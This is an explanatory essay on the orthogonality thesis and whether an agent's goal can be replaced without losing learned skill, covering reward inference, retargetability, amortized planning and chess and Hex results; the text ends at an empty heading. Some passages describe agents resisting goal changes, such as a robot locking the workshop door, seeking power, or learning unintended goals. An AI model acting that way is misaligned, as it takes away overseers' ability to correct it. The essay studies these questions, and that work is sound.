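# Whether an Agent's Goals Can Be Separated from Its Learned Heuristics

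## Goals, policies and the orthogonality thesis

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. Delivery robots, chess programs, animals and people are all agents. Skilled agents rely heavily on heuristics, which are stored shortcuts that narrow or replace deliberation. A taxi driver, for example, knows the good route at rush hour without comparing every street. Agents learn these shortcuts through practice in pursuit of a goal, which raises the question of whether the goal can be separated from them.

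Whether an agent's goals can be separated from its heuristics, or learned shortcuts, matters to AI safety researchers because it bears on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could have more or less any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Some critics reply that a real agent's intelligence consists largely of these heuristics, and that because a goal shaped them, nobody could replace the goal without retraining the agent. Evaluating this reply requires some terms, mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error against a numerical score.

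### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels along a hospital corridor of five rooms, numbered 1 to 5, with the laboratory in room 5. The *state* is the robot's situation. Here the room number is enough to describe it, but in a real building the state would also include the battery charge, the parcels on board and the people in the way. An *action* is something the robot can do, which here is moving one room left or right. The *reward function* R(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s, which defines the objective. Here the reward is 1 for moving into the laboratory, which ends the run, and 0 for every other move.

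A *policy*, written π, is a rule that maps each state directly to an action. "Go right in every room" is a policy, and it is the best one for this reward function. A policy for five rooms fits in a small table, but one for a robot that steers by camera images would more likely be a neural network.

Rewards often arrive late, so the robot needs some way to compare a reward now with a reward several moves away. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, defines the return from time t as the sum of all rewards from then on, each shrunk by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

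G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

The *value function*, V_π(s), is the agent's expected return if it starts in state s and follows policy π. If γ = 0.9 and the policy is always to go right, room 4 has a value of 1, because the next move earns the reward. Room 3 has a value of 0.9, room 2 of 0.81 and room 1 of 0.729. An agent that knows these values can act well just by moving to the neighbouring room with the higher value. With γ = 0, the agent would be "myopic", in Murphy's word. Rooms 1 to 3 would all have a value of zero, so the robot would have no reason to prefer either direction until it was next door to the laboratory.

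A *world model* is the part of an agent that predicts what follows from an action. The robot's world model contains facts such as "moving right from room 3 leads to room 4", but it doesn't mark the laboratory as a good place to be. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, lists the model as the one optional element of a reinforcement learning system. Model-based methods use one, while model-free methods look for a good policy by trial and error alone. A robot that has travelled up and down the corridor ten thousand times and kept only the table "go right" is a model-free agent.

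The last piece is the *planner*, which carries out runtime search: it compares possible actions or plans at the moment of decision.

### The fully factored agent

In the tidiest arrangement of these parts, the planner proposes a sequence of moves, and the world model predicts the states it would lead to. The reward function scores those states and moves, and the planner adds up the scores. The planner tries other sequences, carries out the first move of the best one, and then starts again.

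In this design, the world model and the planner supply all of the robot's competence, and the reward function specifies its whole goal. An engineer can replace any of these three parts without changing the others. Given the map of a different hospital, the robot pursues the same objective there. Replacing a planner that looks five moves ahead with one that looks twenty moves ahead makes the robot better at pursuing that objective. If the engineer rewrites the reward function to give the 1 for entering the pharmacy in room 1, the robot turns round and heads left on its next decision, without any practice.

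The model-free robot, by contrast, kept only the table. Rewriting its reward function has no effect on its behaviour, because the reward function was used during training and isn't used when the policy runs. The robot will keep rolling towards the laboratory, but an engineer who looks inside it for that goal will find four entries that read "go right" and none that reads "laboratory".

Some designs fall in between. A *goal-conditioned policy*, π(a | s, g), is trained on many goals and takes the goal g as an input alongside the state s. In the simplest version that Murphy describes, the reward is 1 when the state matches the goal and 0 otherwise. A robot with such a policy could go to whichever room a nurse typed in. But this input accepts only the kind of goal the designers built it for, here a room number, so the nurse could not use it to tell the robot to keep the corridor clear during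 visiting hours.

### The thesis in Bostrom's wording

The factored agent illustrates well what the philosopher Nick Bostrom meant when he named the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes are at right angles, as on a graph, so a position on one does not determine the position on the other. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Delivering parcels is the robot's final goal, while charging its battery is an instrumental goal, which it pursues in order to make deliveries. In Bostrom's deliberately odd examples of final goals, an artificial agent might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi, or maximising the number of paperclips.

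Bostrom uses "intelligence" in a narrow sense, to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He takes an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, because the man could still plan superbly and so be intelligent in this sense. For the same reason, the thesis does not require morality to be subjective. Even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational being, a machine could lack the faculty needed to grasp them and still be excellent at achieving its goals.

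The words "more or less" cover some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, who defended the thesis in *General purpose intelligence*, accepted that it is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. These exceptions are minor, and views about AI don't depend on them.

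Bostrom also noted that for an agent to "have" a set of motivations, the set may need to be functionally integrated with the agent's decision processes, which would take processing power and perhaps intelligence. He counted this among the "weak constraints", but it deserves more attention than he gave it. If the argument from learned heuristics is right, the constraint is not weak, because an agent short of computing power might have to rebuild most of what it knows how to do in order to integrate a goal with its decision processes.

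### Yudkowsky's weak and strong forms

Yudkowsky's encyclopedia-style entry *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is that for any tractable goal, such as making paperclips, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form is that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unusually complicated, because the only difficulty the goal adds is that of working out which actions would achieve it.

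He explains the strong form by imagining that aliens offer humanity enormous wealth for every paperclip it makes. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many paperclips, and they would remember to eat, do research and maintain the factories along the way. According to the strong form, an agent that simply prefers paperclips, without being paid, can be at least as good at making them as the paid humans would be. The thesis allows for goals that nobody could achieve for any payment, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. An agent with that goal would do badly too.

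The strong form of the thesis would be false if a paperclip-loving agent could keep its goal only by staying too dim to notice how pointless paperclips are. Humans bribed to make paperclips would then outperform it, because its goal would have limited its intelligence. Yudkowsky says explicitly that he means the thesis as an empirical claim, not one that is true by definition.

Both forms are claims about what designs exist, and neither implies that every design will accept every goal. Yudkowsky himself gives a counterexample. AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent, can only care about functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, so it would not be easy to make it care about diamonds in the outside world. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a longer copy of the same entry, adds that particular agent architectures may not be orthogonal. Finding one network whose goal is hard to change therefore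 doesn't refute the weak form.

The longer copy also includes an exchange about how capable the paperclip agent has to be. Yudkowsky proposed that the thesis is true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about equally advanced in its technology. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had assumed a stricter standard, under which the efficiency gap must shrink to zero as the systems become more sophisticated. He thought 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high even if the paperclip agent needed to be only 50% as efficient, though at that level he would at least have called the thesis "very likely". He also thought human values were much more likely than paperclips to be an exception. The exchange doesn't settle whether the thesis is true, but thresholds like these turn the question into how much efficiency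 a particular kind of machine loses by having a given goal, which one can try to measure.

### Why the thesis matters for AI risk

According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence does not guarantee good values, so making AI systems more capable does not necessarily make them safer. Yudkowsky says that it is possible to build a nice AI, but also possible to botch the attempt, in which case the AI will not decide to be nice anyway. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the same point about training. Developers may succeed in producing a system that is very good at means-ends reasoning, but this does not guarantee that its final goals will include human welfare or an aversion to power.

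The instrumental convergence thesis, also from Bostrom's paper, adds to the worry. According to this thesis, a wide range of final goals give an agent reasons to take the same intermediate steps. For example, a parcel-delivery robot has a reason to stay in operation, because it can't deliver parcels once it is switched off. It also has a reason to keep its present goal, because with a new goal it would stop working towards the old one. A capable agent might therefore resist an attempt to replace its goal. Learned heuristics would be a separate obstacle to replacing the goal, because they are part of how the agent is built and would remain even if it cooperated fully with its engineers.

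The orthogonality thesis supports less than people sometimes take from it. Bostrom noted that he was claiming only logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligent agent some chosen goal might be very hard in practice. The thesis is also not a claim about how often each pairing of goal and intelligence will occur. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds an ambiguity between possibility and likelihood in Armstrong's defence of the thesis, where he first claims that such agents can exist and then that high intelligence puts very little constraint on goals. Many readers would take the second claim to mean that all goals are about equally likely, which is a far stronger claim and would need its own evidence. Developers choose what to train on, so the goals of the systems they build are not a random sample of possible goals.

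### Agents that have to economise

Yudkowsky's most concrete argument for the thesis relies on designs that researchers have already written down. These are formulas for idealised agents that leave open the utility function, the rule that scores outcomes, and work with any function one puts in. Such agents are fully factored, but they need an impractical amount of computation. As of early 2017, the most developed of them needed computing time that grew roughly as an exponential of an exponential in the size of the statements it reasoned about. Yudkowsky replies that nobody has given a reason why more efficient versions should be available for benevolent goals but not for making paperclips.

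That seems right, but it only compares one goal with another. It does not show that an agent's goal can still be replaced after the agent has been made more efficient. There could be an excellent, efficient laboratory robot and an equally excellent, efficient pharmacy robot, but no easy way to turn one into the other.

Real agents have to limit how much they compute. The robot in the five-room corridor can plan everything from scratch. Murphy explains that standard methods compute the best policy exactly when there are few states and the world model is known. When part of the situation is hidden, as it is for any robot that cannot see round a corner, the agent has to plan over probability distributions instead of known states. Murphy calls computing the exact solution in this case "wildly intractable", even with a perfect world model. Designers therefore settle for approximations. One common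 way to save computation is amortization, which means doing the planning once, in training, and storing the result so that it can be reused with little computation.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to the orthogonality thesis. It calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes an absolute separation between values and intelligence, where intelligence includes knowledge and heuristics as well as reasoning. The paper argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is plausible for animals, but it doesn't refute the thesis. Bostrom's claim is about which combinations of intelligence and goal are possible, and a mind whose values shaped everything it learned could still value paperclips. The objection does cast doubt on whether an engineer could replace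 an agent's reward function and leave everything the agent has learned in working order. A further question is whether this could be done in an agent with limited computation.

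## What it means for a goal to be separable from skill

A goal can be separable from an agent's skill in at least three senses. In the behavioural sense, a goal is separable if an outside observer can split what the agent does into a goal and a way of pursuing it, and only one such split fits. In the structural sense, it is separable if the agent contains a part that an engineer can replace so that the agent competently pursues something else. In the economic sense, a goal is more separable the less data and computation it takes to change it. A goal can be separable in some of these senses and not others, though people easily confuse them because a goal that nobody can infer from an agent's behaviour sounds like one that nobody could replace.

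### Reading a goal from behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a machine could work out what people want by watching what they do. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a "planner" that takes a reward function as input and outputs a policy. This planner includes all of the person's biases and mistakes, so it covers more than the search component of the delivery robot. The pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

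For any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π. This is true because one possible planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives. So an observer who knows the policy perfectly but knows nothing about the planner cannot rule out any reward function.

Suppose an observer sees the delivery robot go right in every room. All of these pairs fit:

- a competent planner, with a reward of 1 for entering the laboratory
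- a planner that outputs "go right" regardless, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a greedy planner that looks only at the next move, with a reward of 1 for each move right
- a planner that picks the move with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for each move right
- a planner that works for the exact opposite of its reward function, with a reward of −1 for entering the laboratory

The last pair describes a robot whose goal is to stay out of the laboratory and which is perfectly incompetent at it.

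Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity can't be used to rule out every pair except the one with the competent planner. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner of any compatible pair on its reward function yields the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three degenerate pairs in the middle of the list consist of the policy plus a few lines of code, so they are among the simplest available. The sign-flipped pair at the end needs only two extra minus signs. These results hold for any programming language that can express such basic operations briefly.

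They also conjecture that the pair a sensible person would endorse is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Their evidence is that a full account of a human being would have to state the size of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational. This evidence is persuasive for humans but less so for a program that searches for checkmate, where the sensible pair is short. Even there, the sensible pair can only tie with the degenerate pairs in simplicity, because a short description of the policy makes them short as well.

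The ambiguity shrinks if the observer may assume that the agent is rational. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the methods that economists and computer scientists use to infer preferences on this assumption. Some ambiguity remains, because one can take any function h that assigns a number to each state and build a new reward function that leads to the same behaviour:

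r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·(expected h of the next state) − h(s)

In the corridor, let h be the value of each room, with γ = 0.9 and h = 0 for the laboratory, where the run ends. The new reward function gives 0 for every move right and a penalty of 0.15 to 0.19 for every move left from rooms 2, 3 and 4. Going right is still the best policy, even though entering the laboratory no longer earns a reward.

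The two reward functions can lead to different behavior if the building changes. Suppose builders open a door from the far left of room 1 straight into the laboratory. A robot in room 2 that gets a reward of 1 for entering the laboratory should now go left, since that takes two moves instead of three. A robot that is penalized for moving left should keep going right. Watching a rational agent in more environments therefore helps identify its reward function. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing such an agent in two environments whose transition rules differ enough identifies the reward function up to a constant. If the planner is unknown, watching the agent in more environments need not help. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to bring in "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, as people do all the time when they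 judge each other.

### Beliefs and utilities

One can also trade an agent's beliefs against its utilities. Suppose the robot has one parcel and time for one trip, and only one of the laboratory and the pharmacy is open. It gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. A delivery is worth 2 at the laboratory and 4 at the pharmacy, and a trip to a closed door is worth 0. The laboratory trip has an expected utility of 1/2 × 2 = 1 and the pharmacy trip 1/2 × 4 = 2, so the robot goes to the pharmacy.

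Another robot thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the laboratory is the one open, and values a laboratory delivery at 1 and a pharmacy delivery at 4. Its expected utilities are 2/3 and 4/3. The ratio is 1 to 2 for both robots, so both go to the pharmacy. Nobody could tell from their trips whether a robot values laboratory deliveries more or merely thinks the laboratory is more likely to be open. In general, an agent's choices don't change if we multiply the probability of a possible world by some factor, divide every utility in that world by the same factor, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

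Economists often fix the beliefs by assuming they match the true probabilities, which Rawat and Rust describe as a strong assumption. If both places are open half the time, the observer can set the probabilities to 1/2 and work out the relative utilities. But even this would not tell the observer what the agent will do somewhere new. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an AI system chooses optimally and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it has been observed, and that the observer can see how much utility it gets. They then give an example in which the observer still cannot determine the system's next choice.

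In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Treatment A works for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%, and the AI knows exactly how outcomes correlate with blood pressure. Then every patient starts taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Two causal models that agree on all the earlier data now make different predictions. The first predicts that A will work for 20% of these patients and B for 80%, while the second predicts 80% for A and 40% for B. The AI will prescribe B if it has learned the first model and A if it has learned the second. Its past behaviour is the same either way, so even an observer who knows its goal can't tell which model it has learned. In other cases, an observer can rule out some decisions, and this is easier when the new condition was already common in the old data.

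### Looking inside

Suppose the fully factored robot stores its goal, "laboratory", in a memory register. Every pair on the list above still fits what someone watching in the corridor would see. But an engineer can open the robot, change the register to "pharmacy" and watch it turn round. The goal is therefore inseparable in the behavioural sense but separable in the structural one. The ambiguity results still hold, because they concern what one can learn from a policy, whereas the engineer changed a part and observed the effect.

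A goal can also be separable in the economic sense but not the structural sense, or the reverse. The model-free robot has no goal part, but its table is so small that retraining it for the pharmacy would take a moment. A planning robot in a vast hospital might have a goal register that is easy to change, yet need a week of computation to find decent routes to each new destination. Retargeting is hard in the economic sense when an agent needs a lot of data and compute to reach a set level of skill at the new objective, as this robot does.

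### Retargetable decision processes

A formal definition in the literature sounds like the structural sense and is easy to confuse with it. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, consider a process that selects outcomes according to some parameter θ, such as a reward function. Let f(X | θ) be the probability that it selects an outcome in the set X. The process is simply retargetable from set A to set B if there is a way φ of reshuffling the parameter such that, for every θ,

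if f(B | θ) < f(A | θ), then f(A | φ·θ) < f(B | φ·θ).

Turner and Tadepalli call a process retargetable from outcome A to outcome B if one fixed reshuffle turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B. Their example is a simplified game of Pac-Man in which the player either dies to a ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. If these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, a player that maximises utility will choose to die. Swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry makes it survive. Because there are two ways to survive and one way to die, each set of utilities that favours death has two reshuffled counterparts that favour survival. Turner and Tadepalli use this kind of counting to argue that retargetable processes tend to keep their options open.

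The definition does not require skill. A process that ignores θ and picks one of the three outcomes at random counts as retargetable from death to survival, because the condition applies only to parameters that make a process favour death, and this process has none. A process that always picks the ghost is not retargetable.

For reinforcement learning, they define retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the resulting policy. If θ is the reward function used to train the model-free delivery robot, the process is retargetable from the laboratory to the pharmacy, because swapping the rewards and training again produces a pharmacy robot. If θ is a reward function supplied after training, the finished robot is like the player that always picks the ghost, since it goes to the laboratory whatever θ is.

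Turner and Tadepalli argue that better learning algorithms tend to be more retargetable. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explored too little to leave the first room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of item rewards could get it to train a policy that went further. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores much more of the game and could probably be aimed at many more outcomes. Their argument seems right, but it is about what an algorithm can produce from a fresh network and doesn't address how hard it is to redirect a trained one.

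### Resistance and unintended goals

Inseparability is also different from an agent's resistance to having its goal changed, which the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. A factored robot with a good enough planner might lock the workshop door to stop anyone from changing its goal, even though changing its register would take a second. The model-free robot would never lock the door, because its table contains only moves left and right, but it has no register to change.

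Whether a goal is separable is also a different question from whether it is the one the designers intended. Turner and Tadepalli point out that rewards modify a network during training but don't guarantee that it will pursue reward in new situations. If the laboratory was always at the right-hand end of the corridor during training, the robot might learn to head for the right-hand end, and nobody would notice until the laboratory moved. That unintended goal could be stored in a separate register or spread across the whole network. A robot could also have exactly the goal its designers intended, and they might still have no way to replace it.

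### The argument from stored solutions

The argument that learned heuristics tie an agent to its goal concerns the structural and economic senses. The researcher Beren Millidge gave a compact version of it in 2023, in a post called *Orthogonality is expensive*. Laid out in steps, and with a further conclusion that critics of the orthogonality thesis might want to draw, it runs as follows:

- **P1.** Efficient agents with limited computing power store the results of planning.
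- **P2.** What they store depends on the goal they were planning for.
- **P3.** Their world models also keep only what that goal needs.
- **P4.** Training does not by itself place the goal in a replaceable part.
- **C1.** So changing the goal costs the agent competence, which only further learning restores.
- **C2.** So intelligence and goals are not freely combinable.

Millidge supports P1 with the usual case for amortization, which he thinks is worth the loss of flexibility for an agent with one task or a few similar ones. For P2, he notes that a policy learned for one reward function may be very bad for another. His version of P3 is narrower than the one above, covering only agents that learn solely from reward, as in the original work on deep Q-learning (DQN). Such an agent never learns information it can ignore without losing reward, and it cannot recover that information later. P3 might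 not apply to an agent that also learned to predict things irrelevant to its reward.

P4 is only implicit in the post, and the argument looks weakest there. The qualifier "by itself" matters because a designer can train a goal-conditioned policy instead. One reader replied to Millidge that foundation models, large networks trained on very broad data, already have a limited version of this flexibility, since they can pursue any goal that is plausible given their training data.

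C1 doesn't follow from P1 and P2 alone. Suppose a robot has stored routes to the laboratory but has also kept a complete map and a planner. If its new goal is to reach the pharmacy, the stored routes are useless, but it can plan a route from the map. Planning is slower because it takes extra computation, but it requires no extra learning. P3 rules out this case by removing parts of the map, and P4 rules out simply exchanging a component. Even together, the four premises support only the claim that changing the goal requires some extra learning. Millidge describes a trade-off curve with full factoring at one end and different designs at different points along it. He says the important question is how steep the curve is, but he doesn't estimate this. If changing the goal typically required 1% of the original training, C1 would be true but would hardly matter.

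Millidge doesn't draw C2. He distinguishes orthogonality in design, which means that one could build an agent for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, which means that an agent could switch between arbitrary goals while operating. He argues only against expecting orthogonality at runtime by default. This distinction was originally in a footnote, but Millidge moved it into the main text after a reader objected that orthogonality in design was the core of the thesis. He also said he needed a better name for his own subject, perhaps "well factoredness".

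Orthogonality can hold in design without holding at runtime, because there could be a capable agent for every goal even if no single agent could pursue every goal capably. Bostrom's thesis is about design, so C1 does not imply C2 if C2 is read as denying that thesis. A critic would also have to show that for some goals, no training process can produce a capable agent, or that doing so takes far more resources than it does for other goals. The premises about stored solutions give no reason to believe either claim, because an agent that starts out with an unusual goal can store solutions for that goal.

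## Planning at run time and stored solutions

P1, the first premise of the argument from stored solutions, is that efficient agents with limited computing power store the results of planning. Some version of this must be true, because planning every decision from scratch is infeasible in all but the smallest problems. It is less clear how much an agent has to store, and whether it saves anything by storing solutions that serve only one goal.

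### Direct and amortized optimization

Suppose an agent in situation x has to choose an action y. Let f(y; x) be the cost of that action, so that a lower cost means the action serves the goal better. In *direct optimization*, the agent searches for the best action at the moment of decision:

y*(x) = argmin_y f(y; x)

The right-hand side means "the y for which f(y; x) is smallest". The factored delivery robot works this way. In *amortized optimization*, a designer trains a model ŷ_θ, such as a neural network with adjustable parameters θ, so that its outputs have a low average cost over the situations the agent is likely to meet:

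θ* = argmin_θ E_x[ f(ŷ_θ(x); x) ]

Here E_x is the average over those situations. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) also describes a version in which the designer solves many problems the slow way and trains the model to copy the solutions. In both versions, the trained agent gets its action by running the model once.

Both formulas contain the goal, f. A direct optimizer uses f at every decision, while what Amos calls a *fully amortized* model maps the situation to a solution without accessing f. Rewriting the reward function therefore redirected the factored robot but not the model-free one.

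Amortization can save a lot of computing time. In one of Amos's examples, finding good compressed descriptions for a batch of 1,024 images of handwritten digits took 8 seconds from scratch, while a trained network produced descriptions of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds. Amos says full amortization tends to work best when the solutions are predictable and the situations are not too varied.

A *semi-amortized* model falls between these designs because it uses both f and what it has learned. For example, it might start from a learned guess and improve it in a few steps, using f at each one. If an engineer replaces f, the steps will move towards the new goal, though perhaps from a bad starting point. Amortization doesn't by itself commit an agent to a single goal, since a goal-conditioned policy is also amortized and takes a description of the goal as part of x.

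### Why exhaustive planning fails

If an agent has b options at each move and looks d moves ahead, it has b^d sequences to compare. The delivery robot in room 1 has two options and needs four moves to reach the laboratory, which makes 2^4 = 16 sequences. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, and a game lasts about 80 moves, counting both players' moves. That makes 35^80 sequences, or about 10^123.

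*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a match in which the chess program Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second. At that speed, going through every possible sequence of moves would take around 10^108 years. Examining each position only once would take less time, because many sequences lead to the same position. But *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, puts the number of chess positions at 10^47, which would still take more than 10^31 years to examine. In one minute, Stockfish could look about six moves ahead.

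A chess program therefore has to cut the search down. It can stop before the end of the game and estimate how good the position is, which reduces d, or it can ignore most of the legal moves, which reduces b. Both usually rely on stored knowledge about what tends to win. However, some shortcuts don't depend on the program's goal. Alpha-beta pruning skips lines of play that are provably worse than one the program has already found, and it works with any way of scoring positions in which one player's gain is the other's loss. So the size of the search tree shows that planners need shortcuts, but not that every shortcut must be a stored solution for a particular goal.

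### AlphaZero's loop

AlphaZero, the program that Silver and colleagues built at DeepMind, combines search and stored knowledge and improves each with the other. It has one neural network with two outputs. For any board position s, the network gives a list of move probabilities p, which serve as the policy, and a number v, which estimates the outcome of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The program starts with random parameters and plays against itself, repeating these steps:

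1. The program runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows moves that have a high probability in p, have led to high values so far, and have had few visits.
2. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program usually takes v as its estimate there and doesn't play on to the end.
3. The program counts how many simulations went through each legal move, converts the counts into probabilities π, and picks its move from them.
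4. At the end of the game, the rules give the result z, and the program adjusts the network to reduce the loss (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term of the loss trains v to predict results, the second trains p to match the outcome of the search, and the last keeps the parameters small. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 10%, and 480 of the 800 simulations then went through it. Training would push the network's probability for that move towards 60%, so the next search would start from a better guess. Training repeated this process, known as amortization, over 44 million games of chess.

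AlphaZero lost none of the games in a 100-game match against Stockfish, even though it searched far fewer positions per second (80,000). It did much more arithmetic on each position, so the difference in total computation was smaller than the difference in search speed suggests. Still, its stored knowledge let it ignore most of the search tree.

Suppose that after training, an engineer changes the rules so that a draw counts as a win for Black. The search would apply the new score whenever a simulation reached the end of a game. But few simulations get that far from the middle of a game, and the rest would rely on v, which still estimates results under the old rules. It would underrate every drawish position for Black, so averaging over many positions wouldn't cancel the errors. Silver and colleagues suggest that the search usually copes well with errors in v because they tend to cancel when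 averaged. The engineer could compensate by giving the program more time, since a larger search reaches the end of the game more often. AlphaZero is therefore partly retargetable without retraining, but it needs more computation at run time. Variants of chess offer a way to measure how much more.

### When storing a policy pays

Whether an agent should store a policy for a goal depends on how many decisions it will make toward that goal. Suppose search takes 1,000 units of computation per decision, running a stored policy takes 1, and training the policy takes 1,000,000. For n decisions, search takes 1,000n units and the policy takes 1,000,000 + n. These are equal when n = 1,000,000/999, so the stored policy uses less total computation after about 1,001 decisions.

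| Decisions before the goal changes | Cost of search | Cost of training and running a policy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 1,000,100 |
| 1,001 | 1,001,000 | 1,001,001 |
| 100,000 | 100,000,000 | 1,100,000 |

If the goal changes every 100 decisions, search takes a tenth of the computation that a trained policy does, but if it changes every 100,000 decisions, the policy takes about 90 times less than search. So P1 supports storing solutions for one goal only where the goal is stable. In software, the goal may need to stay stable for only a short time, because a developer can copy a trained network. If a hospital chain used the same network in 1,000 identical robots, it would make up for the computation spent on training after about one decision per robot.

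The example assumes that every new goal requires repeating the whole training. If an existing policy could learn a new goal with 1% of the original training effort, or 10,000 units, storing solutions would take less total effort than searching after about ten decisions. This weakens the inference from P1 to C1, the conclusion that changing the goal makes the agent less competent. When retraining takes a lot of effort, an agent with frequently changing goals does better to keep searching, so it has few stored solutions to lose. Storing solutions makes sense even for short-lived goals if retraining takes little effort, but replacing the goal is then easy as well. C1 matters most for a system that trained for a long time on one goal that its owners did not expect to change. This could well be the situation of an AI system whose developers discover after training that they gave it the wrong objective.

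A goal-conditioned policy is a third option. If training on many goals takes ten times as much computation as training on one, or 10,000,000 units, the policy uses less computation overall than planning at run time after about 10,010 decisions, however often the goal changes. If the goal changes every 100 decisions, that is about 100 goals, all of which must be of a kind the policy has learned to handle.

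Speed can also matter more than the total amount of computation. A robot that is about to hit a trolley can't search for eight seconds, even if it will never face the same situation again. Amos notes that reinforcement learning researchers almost exclusively use learned policies for control problems, where the policy often has to run fast. When an agent has to act this quickly, it may have to store solutions even for a goal that it won't keep for long.

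### Exchanging training for search

The 1,000 and the 1,000,000 in the example are invented, but *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training can replace search in a real game, Hex. Two players take turns placing tokens, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Hex is convenient because enlarging the board is enough to make the game harder.

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by having them play each other, with perfect play as the reference point. Every model searched 64 positions per move during training. For the 9×9 board, Jones then varied the number of positions searched per move during play from 1 to 512.

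He found that training a program with ten times as much computation let it use about one-fifteenth as much computation during play with no loss of strength. At that rate, 100 times as much training computation would reduce the computation needed during play by a factor of about 225. This held down to a search of a single position, at which point the program just plays the network's choice.

Jones had expected improving play to take much less computation during a game than during training, and he was surprised that one could substitute for the other so easily. He suggests that they differ because a search only has to deal with the position on the board, while training has to improve play over all the positions that might come up. The extra training is therefore worthwhile only if the agent will meet many of those positions with the same objective each time. He did not change the objective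 in his experiment.

The rate of fifteen for ten may not hold outside Hex. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that playing strength rose considerably more slowly with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago than in Jones's Hex data.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to build a chess program that plays without search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, with 50 milliseconds for each estimate. This gave them about 15 billion estimates. They then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict these estimates. The largest network had 270 million parameters. To play, the program runs the network on each legal move and picks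 the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

This network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, each of which required getting the whole sequence of moves right. Fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it could not have memorised most of the answers. In fast games against humans on Lichess it reached an Elo rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. (The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results against each other.) Its rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap: humans tend to resign in lost positions while programs play on, the ratings of humans and programs may not be comparable, and programs may take better advantage of the network's occasional tactical mistakes.

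Search still made a large difference to other programs. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, AlphaZero's value network was rated 1992 when it looked only one move ahead, while AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move was rated 2470. The corresponding ratings for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same type, were 2418 and 2858. A 440-point gap means that the stronger player should score about 93% of the available points. Ruoss and colleagues' own network was rated 2299, and the version of Stockfish that had labelled its data was rated 2711.

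Amortization can also lose information that an agent needs. Ruoss and colleagues converted every forced checkmate into a 100% chance of winning, however many moves away it was, so their network could not tell a mate in three from a mate in five. It sometimes switched between winning plans and failed to win. They fixed this by using Stockfish when the top five moves all looked certain to win, so the final system still used some search. The labels also would not help an engineer who wanted the program to win as quickly as possible or to prolong the game, because they no longer record the number of moves to checkmate.

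These results support one part of P1, that agents *can* store the results of planning, but they are weaker evidence that doing so is efficient. Labelling the data took 8,864 days of Stockfish's time, enough for it to choose about 510 million moves at its usual 1.5 seconds each, and training required further computation. Ruoss and colleagues also describe their models as impractically slow. A network may also do some search internally as it computes its output, and counting the moves a program explicitly examines would not reveal this.

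### Reasoning models

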